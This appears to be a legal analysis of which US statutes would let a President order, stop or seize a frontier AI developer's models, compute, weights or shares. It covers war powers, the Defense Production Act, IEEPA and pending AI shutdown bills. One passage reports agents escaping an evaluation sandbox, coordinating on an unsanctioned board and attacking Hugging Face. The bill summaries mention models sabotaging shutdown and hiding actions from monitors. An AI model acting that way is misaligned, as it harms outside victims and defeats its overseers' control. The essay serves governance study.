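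On the narrow reading, weights are a tool, while the listed examples all carry a message to a person. People use weights to write software or search for security flaws, and nobody can learn much by reading the numbers themselves. The government could cite *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian customers and agreed to help them build chemical plants. The court accepted the Treasury's rule that the exception covers only material that was "fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal. That rule might help the government restrict hosted access, because a model writes each answer after the customer asks for it. But the court deferred to the Treasury's interpretation, and since 2024 judges have had to decide such questions for themselves.

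A court might well distinguish between open and closed models. An order against releasing weights to the public looks like censorship, and the First Amendment would reinforce the exception. Sending secret weights to one foreign company under a commercial contract looks more like selling industrial software. Hosted access is probably even easier to restrict, because the customer is buying a continuing service and never receives the weights.

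The exception does not protect some exports that the government already controls under other laws. But it identifies those exports by citing sections of an export statute that Congress repealed in 2018, so lawyers could argue about whether controls under the replacement statute count. The government could also avoid the exception by using the replacement statute directly. In January 2025 Commerce used that statute to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, though it announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, the export regulations treat even showing controlled items to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so they could affect who works on a model as well as who buys it. But the regulations generally don't cover software that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions, so they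 are a poor way to stop a company from giving its weights away.

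## What has to happen before each power can be used

The triggers in the production statutes, the enemy-property laws and IEEPA would determine which powers a President could use in an AI emergency. Most of the production triggers suit a shortage of goods, but the AI emergency that people fear most is a dangerous system that someone must stop.

### What Frankfurter's list of statutes shows

Justice Frankfurter attached to his Supreme Court opinion in the steel case a table of the laws that had authorized seizures. He concluded that Congress thought seizure "so drastic a power" that it set limits every time. Some laws applied only in war, and others only to an "urgent and impending need". Some allowed seizure only after the owner had refused an order or the government had tried and failed to negotiate. Congress often named the agency that would run the plant, and usually wrote detailed rules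 on payment.

Frankfurter also claimed that Congress had always granted the power for a limited period or a defined emergency, or had repealed it soon afterwards. That was an overstatement even in 1952, because Section 18 requires no emergency and has no expiry date. It is still in force 78 years after Congress passed it.

Presidents didn't always keep to the statutory wording, either. When Attorney General Francis Biddle defended the Montgomery Ward seizure to a House committee, he cited the First World War seizure of Smith and Wesson as a precedent for inherent presidential power, arguing that no statute of that war had covered it. Frankfurter replied in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that the officers who took the plant had at least believed they were acting under a statute.

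Frankfurter accepted that repeated practice can sometimes make up for a missing trigger. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Court had upheld a President's withdrawal of public land from private claims because Presidents had done the same thing 252 times over 80 years without objection from Congress. Frankfurter found only three comparable plant seizures, all from 1941, and there is no such practice for AI developers.

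### Radio stations and nuclear material

Two statutes outside the production laws make a useful contrast, because both let officials shut something down.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) has separate rules for radio and wire. The President can close any radio station and have its equipment removed, or let a government department use the station, if he proclaims a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". He can also do so to preserve American neutrality. The Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Director, Office of Government Reports*, dated June 1941, when the country was not yet at war, treated a proclaimed national emergency as enough.

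The 1934 Act did not give the President the same power over telephone and telegraph lines. A committee report of the U.S. Congress noted that his authority over wire systems in the First World War was no longer in force, and in January 1942 Congress extended the section to wire. It chose a stricter trigger, a proclaimed state or threat of war. The wire power ends within six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end it earlier by a resolution that the President cannot veto. (That last check probably did not survive the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes.)

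JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the President's power over communications "unchecked". This is fairly accurate for radio, where he needs only his own proclamation, but less so for wire. In both cases, the section entitles owners to compensation if the government uses or controls a station, but it doesn't mention payment for closing one.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, Congress must declare a war or national emergency before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can use the powers in the U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* (42 U.S.C. 2138). The Commission may then suspend licences, order plants to operate and "recapture" nuclear material, which means taking back material such as plutonium from a licensed company. A President's own declaration would not be enough. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension and operation in war or national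 emergency* repeats this rule.

The Commission can move much faster under 42 U.S.C. 2236. If it finds a case "of extreme importance" to national defense or to public health and safety, it may recapture the material, or enter and operate the plant, before the usual hearings and any court review. A company might argue that the Commission must at least be revoking its licence, because this provision appears in a subsection about revoked licences. But the provision covers any material a licensee holds, and its reference to acting before the normal procedures suggests that Congress wanted the Commission to be able to act first.

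### The triggers side by side

The last column is partly a prediction, since courts have ruled on few of these findings.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Must the company refuse first? | Role of Congress | Likely court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War or imminent war | President | Yes, for a seizure | None | Light on whether war is imminent, closer on the refusal |
| Naval law, 50 U.S.C. 82 | War | President | No | Appropriates money for orders | Closer if Congress has not declared war |
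| Section 18, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | National-security finding, then an unfilled order | President; Defense or Energy Secretary can make the finding | Yes, or fail to deliver | Authorizes the purchase; 60 days' notice above $25 million | Light on the finding, closer on the default |
| War Labor Disputes Act (lapsed) | Labor dispute that interrupts war production | President, after an investigation | No | Could end the power by resolution | Courts examined whether the Act covered the business |
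| Defense Production Act, Title I | Finding that an order or allocation serves national defense | President or a department | No | Must keep renewing the Act | Light on need, closer on what the text allows |
| Defense Production Act, Title II requisition (lapsed) | Immediate need, with no other source or fair terms available | President or a delegate | No, but other means must fail | None | Little tested |
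| Trading with the Enemy Act, new vesting | War | President | No | Can declare war | Non-enemy owners can sue for return |
| IEEPA, blocking | Foreign threat and declared emergency | President | No | Receives reports; can end the emergency by law | Very light on the emergency, closer on the text |
| IEEPA, confiscation | Armed hostilities or a foreign attack | President | No | As for blocking | Little tested |
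| Section 706, radio | Proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril or other emergency; neutrality | President | No | None | Little tested |
| Section 706, wire | Proclaimed war or threat of war | President | No | Can end the power by resolution, probably invalid | Little tested |
| 42 U.S.C. 2138 | War or national emergency | Congress, then the Commission | No | Must make the declaration | Light on the Commission's finding of need |
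| 42 U.S.C. 2236 | Extreme importance to defense or public safety | Commission | No | None | After the Commission has acted |

Most of these triggers fall into six kinds, which differ in who can bring them about:

- War or imminent war depends on Congress or a foreign enemy, though a President who sends troops into combat can bring it closer himself.
- A national-security finding is in the President's hands, and he or his officials can make one on any day of the year.
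- Refusal of an order depends on the company itself.
- Interrupted production depended mainly on the workers under the 1943 Act, which has lapsed.
- A foreign threat has to come at least in substantial part from abroad, but the President decides whether one exists.
- Armed hostilities need no declaration by Congress, only actual fighting.

The nuclear-safety trigger and the "public peril" part of the radio trigger don't fit any of these, because they respond to danger as such.

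Where Congress left out one condition, it seems to have added another limit. The naval law requires no refusal but applies only in war, Section 18 applies in peacetime but requires a default, and Title I requires neither war nor a default but gives the government no right to take possession. None of the production statutes now in force lets the President seize an American-owned company in peacetime if it has met all its orders.

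### How closely would a court look?

Justice Jackson wrote in his concurrence in the Supreme Court's steel seizure case that "the strongest of presumptions" would support a seizure if the President followed a statute authorizing it, and that the challenger would carry a heavy burden.

The President can also rely on older cases. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a man who had refused to serve in the militia during the War of 1812 disputed his fine. The statute let the President call out the militia if there was "imminent danger of invasion", and the Court held that only he could decide whether that danger existed. Government lawyers would surely cite the case if a developer denied that war was "imminent" under section 4882. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a dispute over closing a naval shipyard, the Court also declined to review a decision that a statute had left to the President's discretion.

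Judges are more willing to decide what a statute means than to question the government's findings. The courts in the Montgomery Ward case disagreed over whether a retailer engaged in "production", but both treated it as a question for judges. In the 2026 tariff case, the Supreme Court decided what "regulate" covered without second-guessing the emergency declarations. Plain facts are also easier to review than predictions. If the government says that a developer refused to deliver, the developer can produce its emails and delivery records. It has much less evidence to offer against a finding that prompt delivery serves national security, especially if the government's evidence is classified.

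Company lawyers should therefore care more about whether the government must wait for a refusal than about a phrase like "national security". A new statute that relied only on such a phrase would leave most of the decision to the President.

### Did the fighting with Iran open the wartime powers?

The war with Iran in 2026 put pressure on weapons supplies. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* cites an April analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which found that the United States might have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions. Defense Secretary Hegseth denied there was a crisis. To boost production, Trump used the Defense Production Act's provision on voluntary agreements, which requires no finding of war, so his action did not test section 4882.

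Section 4882 arguably applied. Its purpose is to get supplies to the armed forces, and they were using up missiles quickly. Jackson himself accepted that "a state of war may in fact exist without a formal declaration", and the words "or when war is imminent" show that Congress did not want the President to have to wait for a declaration. The executive branch may take the same view. President George H. W. Bush included the laws that preceded section 4882 in his 1991 delegation order, issued a week before the Gulf War, which Congress authorized without declaring war. The order is only modest evidence, because officials still needed a presidential determination before using those laws.

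On the other side, Congress has not declared war on any country since 1942. Frankfurter wrote that the United States was not at war in 1952 "in the only constitutional way in which it can be at war", although it had a large army fighting in Korea. Jackson accepted that war can exist without a declaration, but immediately warned that a President must not be able to enlarge his control over the country by sending troops abroad. His warning applies here because, if fighting Iran counts as a "time of war", the President can place compulsory orders with an AI developer in California for anything "necessary", and the section does not require the order to relate to Iran.

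Military courts have decided the question both ways. In *United States v. Anderson* (1968), the highest military appeals court held that the Vietnam War was a "time of war" for a rule about how long the military had to prosecute absent soldiers. Two years later, in *United States v. Averette*, it held that the military could not court-martial a civilian under a law that used the same phrase, because Congress had not declared war. The cases differed mostly in what was at stake. Section 4882 also imposes duties on civilians and makes them liable to imprisonment, so *Averette* is the closer precedent.

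A court would probably defer to the President if he found war imminent and a company sued over an order for missile parts. The government would have a harder time prosecuting an AI developer's chief executive for refusing to supply a model, and could easily lose.

IEEPA's confiscation clause is easier to apply because "armed hostilities" refers to actual fighting. The best counterargument is that Presidents have sometimes read "hostilities" narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration denied that its air campaign in Libya amounted to hostilities under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a President can keep troops in combat without Congress's approval. But that argument relied on Libyan forces being hardly able to fire back, whereas Iran's army said in July that it had hit American bases. The clause also applies if the United States "has been attacked", so those strikes could satisfy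 it even after the fighting stopped. This would matter little to an American developer, because the clause does not reach its own property.

### Four situations

Suppose first that a developer turns down a military contract. That alone triggers none of the powers, because declining an offer is not the same as refusing a compulsory order. The government would first have to place an order, either under Section 18 or, much sooner, under Title I. Only Section 18 could lead to a seizure. Section 4882 would provide another route if the country was at war or close to it. The production statutes handle this situation best of the four.

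These preconditions work much less well for a runaway AI system. From July 11 to 13, 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

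OpenAI cooperated, so the government did not need to compel it. If it had refused to shut the agents down, most of the powers in the table would have been unavailable. Section 18 requires a company to have defaulted on a compulsory order, and OpenAI had not. Both companies were American and the agents came from an American developer, which makes it hard to find the foreign threat that IEEPA requires. Even if the war with Iran had made section 4882 available, the President could only have used it to order products from OpenAI, when all he wanted was for the company to shut the agents down.

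Section 706 comes close to the right remedy, because cutting a data center's outside connections would stop its agents from attacking other companies, whoever controlled the servers. But data centers mostly connect by fiber-optic cable, which falls under the section's wire rules. To use those, the President would have to proclaim a war or a threat of war, and a threat from an American company's software is not obviously either. He could call a wave of such attacks a "public peril", but that trigger applies to radio, not wire. He might cite the fighting with Iran, but a court could well question whether it had anything to do with Hugging Face.

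That leaves Title I, under which officials could try to reassign the chips that the agents were running on, although they would have difficulty defending a shutdown as an allocation. Prosecutors could also ask a judge for a warrant to seize servers as evidence of a computer crime. If both routes failed, a President might act without a statute. Frankfurter deliberately left open whether a President could seize property for a short, stated period if the seizure ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Government lawyers would rely heavily on that sentence, although it did not decide the question.

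If a foreign state stole a developer's weights, the President could use IEEPA almost at once. After declaring an emergency, he could freeze the property of the people and companies behind the theft and bar Americans from dealing with them. Whether he could also confiscate their property depends on whether the theft means that the United States "has been attacked". Governments usually treat spying as something less than an attack, so he probably could not unless the thieves also did serious damage.

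The theft would give the President very little new power over the developer itself, though he might reasonably want to move the remaining copies to a safer place or stop work until someone had fixed the security failure. The company was the victim and refused no order, and carelessness does not trigger the powers in a production statute. Officials could demand information about the company's security under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and could put priority ratings on orders for better equipment.

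Insolvency makes the fewest powers available. Suppose that a developer runs out of money, its cloud provider threatens to cut it off, and the engineers who guard its weights start to leave. Neither bankruptcy nor the loss of staff triggers any of these statutes. Even the 1943 Act would not have applied, because it required a strike or another labor disturbance. Section 18 could apply if the developer had already failed to fill a compulsory order, so a careful official might place one before the collapse. The President would still have to determine that the company could have delivered, which would be hard to justify if it had no staff or compute.

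Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which is permanent, lets the President block a foreign buyer in the bankruptcy sale if the takeover threatens national security, and it bars courts from reviewing his findings. He has no similar power over an American buyer, even one that plans to dismiss the safety team and publish the weights, so the government's simplest option would be to outbid that buyer.

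### Where the production pattern breaks down

All the production statutes in the table deal with shortages. When the government needs more shells, steel or computing than it is getting, they let it place an order, change who gets the supply or keep the plant running. A refused military order and a bankrupt developer whose model the Army already uses both fit this pattern. The runaway agents don't fit it, because OpenAI's systems were doing too much.

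Some of the statutes include powers to stop an activity. Under the naval law, the President can cancel a contract for ships. Under Title I, officials can forbid a company to use a scarce metal. But both powers are usually used to free up supplies for another activity, so they still fit the pattern. IEEPA is a better exception, since it lets the President ban a transaction simply because it is dangerous. However, it covers an emergency like the Hugging Face one only if something foreign is involved.

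The radio and nuclear laws are the exceptions. They let officials close a station or remove plutonium in peacetime because of a danger to the public, even if the company has refused nothing and no foreign enemy is involved. In both industries, a company generally needs federal permission before it starts. The Federal Communications Commission knows who runs a licensed transmitter, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows who holds plutonium. An emergency order therefore goes to a company that has already accepted federal supervision, and it concerns equipment or material that an inspector can find.

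Frontier AI developers need no comparable licence to train a model. If Congress added the words "public peril" to Section 18, it would solve only part of the problem, because officials might still not know which data center to enter or what was running inside it.

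## What an AI developer owns, and what seizure would capture

A President with a valid trigger would still have to decide what to take from a frontier AI developer. The best public inventory of such a company is the prospectus Anthropic filed before its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, which shows that it owns very little hardware. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year and, by June 30, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its total purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion by November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half of that total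 falls due by the end of 2030, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026).

The table tests each asset against the two phrases that largely determine what the government can order and seize under Section 18.

| Asset | Who has it, and where | "Plant, mine, or other facility"? | "Articles or materials"? | What possession would give the government |
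|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, with copies in many data centers | No | Disputed | A working copy, but not the only one |
| Training code | The developer, on its own and rented servers | No | Disputed | The method, as far as anyone wrote it down |
| Training data | A mixture of the developer, publishers, authors and users | No | Disputed | A huge collection in which other people have rights |
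| Compute | Mostly cloud companies, chip lessors and property investors | Probably, but often not the developer's | Chips, but only from a company that supplies them | The capacity to train and run models |
| Staff | Nobody owns them | No | No | Nothing, unless they stay |
| Contracts | The developer and the other party | No | No | Nothing directly |
| Offices and servers abroad | Subsidiaries, landlords and cloud companies | Probably out of reach | Probably out of reach | Little without the company's cooperation |

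### Why one copy of the weights is not enough

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An official could take a copy, and the developer could go on selling the same model. Seizing a steel mill gave the government the use of it and kept everyone else out, including the company, so the old statutes did not need to treat use and exclusion separately.

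To exclude others from a model, the government would have to find every copy. The developer has backups, and it loads the weights onto many machines to serve its customers. Cloud companies that resell the model run it on their own servers. There may also be copies that the developer doesn't know about, and no search could prove that the government had found them all. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes Anthropic's warning that foreign states or its own employees could gain unauthorized access to its models and other proprietary data.

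Copying also complicates compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing or using data the company had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. The Court reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to owning a trade secret. If the Army copied the weights and kept the copy secure, the developer might recover something like a licence fee. The government might owe much of the weights' value if the Army gave the copy to a rival.

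The government would learn more from the training code about how to build the next model. But the code is less useful on its own, because engineers write it for particular chips and a particular network of machines. A developer often has no title to its training data. Authors and publishers hold copyright in much of the text, and customers have privacy rights in their conversations. Seizing the files would not extinguish those rights.

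### Using patents and copyrights under 28 U.S.C. 1498

28 U.S.C. 1498 already lets federal agencies, and contractors acting with the government's authorization and consent, use a patented invention without a licence. The patent owner cannot get an injunction and can only sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". In 1960, Congress added a similar rule for copyrighted works in subsection (b).

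The section requires no triggering event, such as an official finding of an emergency or a refusal by the owner. The threat of using it can be enough to win concessions from the owner, as it was during the anthrax attacks of 2001. Health Secretary Tommy Thompson raised the possibility of buying generic versions of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer soon cut its price to the government by almost half.

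Generic manufacturers already knew how to make Cipro, so Bayer's patent was the only thing stopping them. Section 1498 would be much less useful to an official who wanted a developer's secret model weights. It removes a legal obstacle for someone who already has the weights, but it doesn't require the owner to hand them over, explain how they work or provide access to them.

An AI developer may not hold a copyright in its model weights or in some of its code. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work must have a human author, and weights are produced by an automated training process. Some of the code raises the same question, because Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If nobody owns the copyright, the government needs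 no permission to run the software, but it still has to obtain a copy.

Section 1498 could help the government in two situations. First, a government that had taken over a set of training data could copy the books in it, and their authors would have to seek payment from the United States. Second, the section could matter if a cloud company already had the weights. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so the Pentagon could authorize Amazon to run the model for the military, and any copyright claim would then be against the government. Amazon's contract with Anthropic would still be an obstacle, because the section doesn't excuse a breach of contract. Officials would probably want to add a rated order under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which has a liability shield. Together the two laws might give the military a running model without any order to the developer,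 though Anthropic would surely ask a court to stop it.

### Compute that belongs to another company

Anthropic depends on machines that belong to its suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the main deals in the prospectus, including:

- about $161.2 billion in rent to Broadcom for chips of Google's design
- up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips
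- at least $114.5 billion to Google
- at least $110 billion to Amazon

SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The buildings can have yet another owner. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the investors Macquarie and GIC will fund and own new American data centers that Anthropic will rent.

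If Anthropic defaulted on a Section 18 order, the President still couldn't take facilities belonging to these suppliers, because they hadn't refused an order themselves. What the government could seize could therefore depend heavily on the form of each contract. Under an ordinary cloud contract, Amazon runs the machines and sells their use, so the data center is clearly Amazon's facility. Under a five-year equipment lease, Anthropic has rights in the chips themselves, and the government could argue that they are Anthropic's facility while the lease lasts. A lease is property that the government can take. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the government had to compensate General Motors for occupying part of a warehouse that the company rented.

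Anthropic's newer projects might strengthen the government's argument. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, other companies provide the land, power and data-center operations, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. But even if a court accepted that the leased chips were Anthropic's facility, officials would have seized machines that other companies house and operate.

GIC is Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, so a data center that it partly owns is property in which a foreign country has an interest, as IEEPA requires. The President could then restrict dealings in the building even if the developer inside were entirely American. But IEEPA also requires a foreign threat, and Singapore is a friendly country.

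Google and SpaceX are more exposed to Section 18 because they own much of the compute they use to train their models. But a Google data center can run work for many customers. If the government seized one because Google had not filled an order for Gemini, the seizure could also interrupt Anthropic's training, even though Anthropic had not refused an order.

Whoever controls the developer must also keep paying for its compute. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 30, 2027, or about $5.9 billion a month. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. If every customer stayed, revenue would nearly cover the compute bills but leave nothing for salaries. If customers left, the government would have to cover the shortfall or risk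 losing the machines. The Broadcom leases can be canceled only if one side defaults, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. SpaceXAI could end its deal without a default, because either side can terminate on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027.

### Contracts, foreign servers and two unusual shares

Anthropic only partly controls its customer base. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the company made 47 percent of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google. Those two companies also supply its compute, own shares in it and sell competing models. An order like Truman's could keep existing contracts in force during a seizure, but nobody would have to renew them. A bank that did not want an Army officer running its AI supplier could switch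 to a competitor when its contract ended.

Taking possession of buildings would also achieve less than it did in 1943. Mint reports that Anthropic's registered headquarters is a mail drop in downtown San Francisco. The company has offices elsewhere in the city, but officials who occupied them would find laptops and meeting rooms, and would still need passwords and encryption keys, which employees hold.

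American officials have no authority to enter a data center in London or Tokyo. Courts also presume that Congress legislates for American territory unless it indicates otherwise, and Section 18 doesn't mention property abroad. The practical way to reach a foreign copy is to have the company's managers order overseas staff to delete it. That would probably work if the managers were willing and the foreign government didn't object, but a government that wanted the model for itself might object strongly.

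Whoever controls the company can issue orders about all these things at once. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, therefore suggests that the government might take the controlling shares and leave the assets where they are. Anthropic would keep its leases, employees and contracts, but its directors would answer to the federal government.

Anthropic's voting structure makes control of the company cheaper to seize than its total value suggests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class T stock, through which a trust generally elects a majority of the board, and one Class F share, which gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Neither gives its holder any economic rights. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that its ordinary shares were going on sale at $83 each, which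 values the company at more than $1 trillion. Porcaro thinks a court would award something for the special stock, because control has value, but perhaps far less than the value of the whole company.

Porcaro expects shareholders to sue if the government seizes a founder's controlling share, and accepts that judges might be skeptical of such a novel method. A company could also write its charter so that a special share loses its votes when anyone else acquires it. The more basic difficulty is that no statute now in force authorizes taking an American founder's share, so the government would need a new law. It has taken controlling shares before, in companies such as General Aniline and Film, but only by vesting foreign-owned stock.

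### Would a seized developer decline?

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Under the Thirteenth Amendment, they would be free to resign after a seizure. Many people who write about nationalization expect the best employees to leave and the company to decline as a result.

The fullest version of this argument is in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier developer. He imagines the government forcing Anthropic to produce a model without certain refusals. The staff comply, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their departures force reorganizations that slow other teams. Investors start to worry about political risk, so the company can no longer easily raise money for its compute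 contracts. The government guarantees the contracts in return for board seats and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

This is only a thought experiment, but its main assumption has some support. Much of the knowledge needed to build a model is tacit, meaning that people have it from experience and have never fully written it down. Winthrop's failure to make Bayer's drugs on Bayer's own machines illustrates the problem, and the government has had the same trouble with its own products. In the 1980s it made a classified material called Fogbank for nuclear warheads, then closed the plant. When it needed more in the 2000s, it took years to make the material properly, partly because the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the first workers had never recognized.

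Money does not reliably replace a team, either. Meta offered researchers from other developers enormous pay packages, but jhallard notes that Meta still had not caught up with the leaders when he wrote. Researchers also have little reason to stay where they are unhappy, because California does not enforce non-compete agreements and many senior staff are already rich. A stock-market listing makes it easier for employees to sell their shares.

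Most wartime seizures left the managers and workers in place, and production usually continued. Jhallard's sequence begins with a demand that many employees would find offensive, but fewer people might leave if the government took over a developer only to improve its security and left the projects and pay alone. However, a miner in 1946 could not easily escape a seizure that covered most of the soft-coal industry, whereas an AI researcher could be working for a competitor within weeks.

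A stronger reply is that running an existing model takes much less effort than building the next one. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. The government's needs would be a small part of that 27 percent. Cloud companies already offer Claude from their own data centers, so Anthropic's researchers aren't the only people who can run it. But a model that no one improves soon loses its lead. Jhallard thinks this would happen within a quarter. Losing the lead would matter more for cyber operations than for sorting supply records.

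The developers are also trying to depend less on their researchers. The average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint. Rijo quotes the prospectus's warning that the company "may imminently" reach the threshold it set for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Both claims come from a company that was selling shares, and code volume is a poor measure of scientific judgment. Jhallard himself accepts the general point. He thinks a developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one run by 15 executives with automated research would look more like an ordinary defense contractor.

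### Three aims for a seizure

The government might want to use a model, stop one, or keep a company developing new ones. Whether staff would leave matters much more for some of these purposes than for others. The ratings below are judgments about existing powers, assuming that officials could meet the legal conditions for using them.

| Power | Use a model | Stop a model | Keep developing models |
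|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Good for access already on sale, uncertain if the terms are in dispute | Poor to fair, by reassigning chips | Fair, by keeping suppliers at work |
| Section 18 | Fair, if weights are "articles" | Poor | Poor |
| Wartime laws (10 U.S.C. 4882 and 50 U.S.C. 82) | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| IEEPA and export controls | None | Good for foreign access, indirect at home | None |
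| 28 U.S.C. 1498 | Useful once the government has the file | None | Slight |

Existing law is best suited to cases where the government wants to use a model. For that, the government needs a copy of the weights or a reliable connection to someone else's copy, along with enough chips and a competent operations team. It doesn't need to keep anyone else from using the model, so it helps that weights can be copied. Seizing the company would usually be a mistake in these cases, because the government would risk losing the people who fix faults and build improvements.

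Stopping a model is much harder, because officials would have to shut down every running copy, halt further training and secure the weights. Export rules and allocations could partly achieve the first two, but no current power covers the third. Staff departures would not interfere with a shutdown and might make it easier to enforce. But departing staff would take their know-how to other developers, so a halt at one company might only move the work elsewhere.

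Of the possible aims, existing powers serve continued development worst, because it needs researchers, compute, customers' money and suppliers' goodwill at the same time. Title I could keep cloud companies from putting other customers ahead of the developer, and the government could pay the developer's bills if Congress provided the funds. These measures might keep a developer running through a short crisis, but they would not enable officials to choose promising experiments or persuade scientists to stay.

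### Pressure instead of seizure

Some writers on AI governance argue that the government doesn't need to seize AI developers, because it can get what it wants by gradually increasing its control over them, which they call "soft nationalization". In their view, officials would combine contracts, reporting duties, security clearances, limits on customers and perhaps seats on the board, and would add more controls as worries about national security grew. They would take ownership only as a last resort, since it would be enormously expensive and could damage the American lead they wanted to protect.

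The events of June 2026 support this view. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Commerce lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. An export rule had shut down two models inside the United States without a physical seizure. But the rule left the weights where they were, and it stopped American service because Anthropic chose to switch everything off, presumably since it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. A company with better identity checks might have kept its American service running.

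The earlier dispute with the Pentagon suggests the opposite, since Anthropic sued rather than accept the contested terms. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, so losing federal business alone was not much of a threat. The supply-chain designation could do more harm by frightening other customers.

Officials can also put pressure on an AI developer in ways that would hardly have affected a steel company. Newsbeast reports that the prospectus lists visa decisions affecting employees among the political risks. Jhallard suggests that the government could steer foreign researchers towards cooperative companies by speeding up some visa renewals and delaying others. He also thinks the government might do best to wait, because automation will leave fewer people able to resist. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders and hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments,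 even a rumor of official displeasure could raise its borrowing costs.

A company with so much to lose may well give the government access to a model or delay a release under pressure alone, so soft nationalization is more plausible than a Truman-style takeover in ordinary times. But pressure takes time and works only if someone at the company can comply. It would not recover stolen weights, and it would be of little use against a developer that was already bankrupt or had lost control of its own system.

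## What an AI control statute could borrow and what it would have to add

Because official pressure has limits, Congress would need a new statute to deal with a model that is out of control, stolen or left without a competent owner. Two pending bills would let officials order a company to stop a model, and a third would make developers hand over copies of their models. None of the three would let the government seize a model or take over the company that made it.

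### What Congress has before it

Members of the House introduced two bills on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, started with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new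 finding.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or killing at least ten people through unintended conduct. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers.

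The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack that preceded it. It excludes incidents during "structured testing" and applies to systems that a company offers to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began during a test of an unreleased model. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, but OpenAI still had not released the model.

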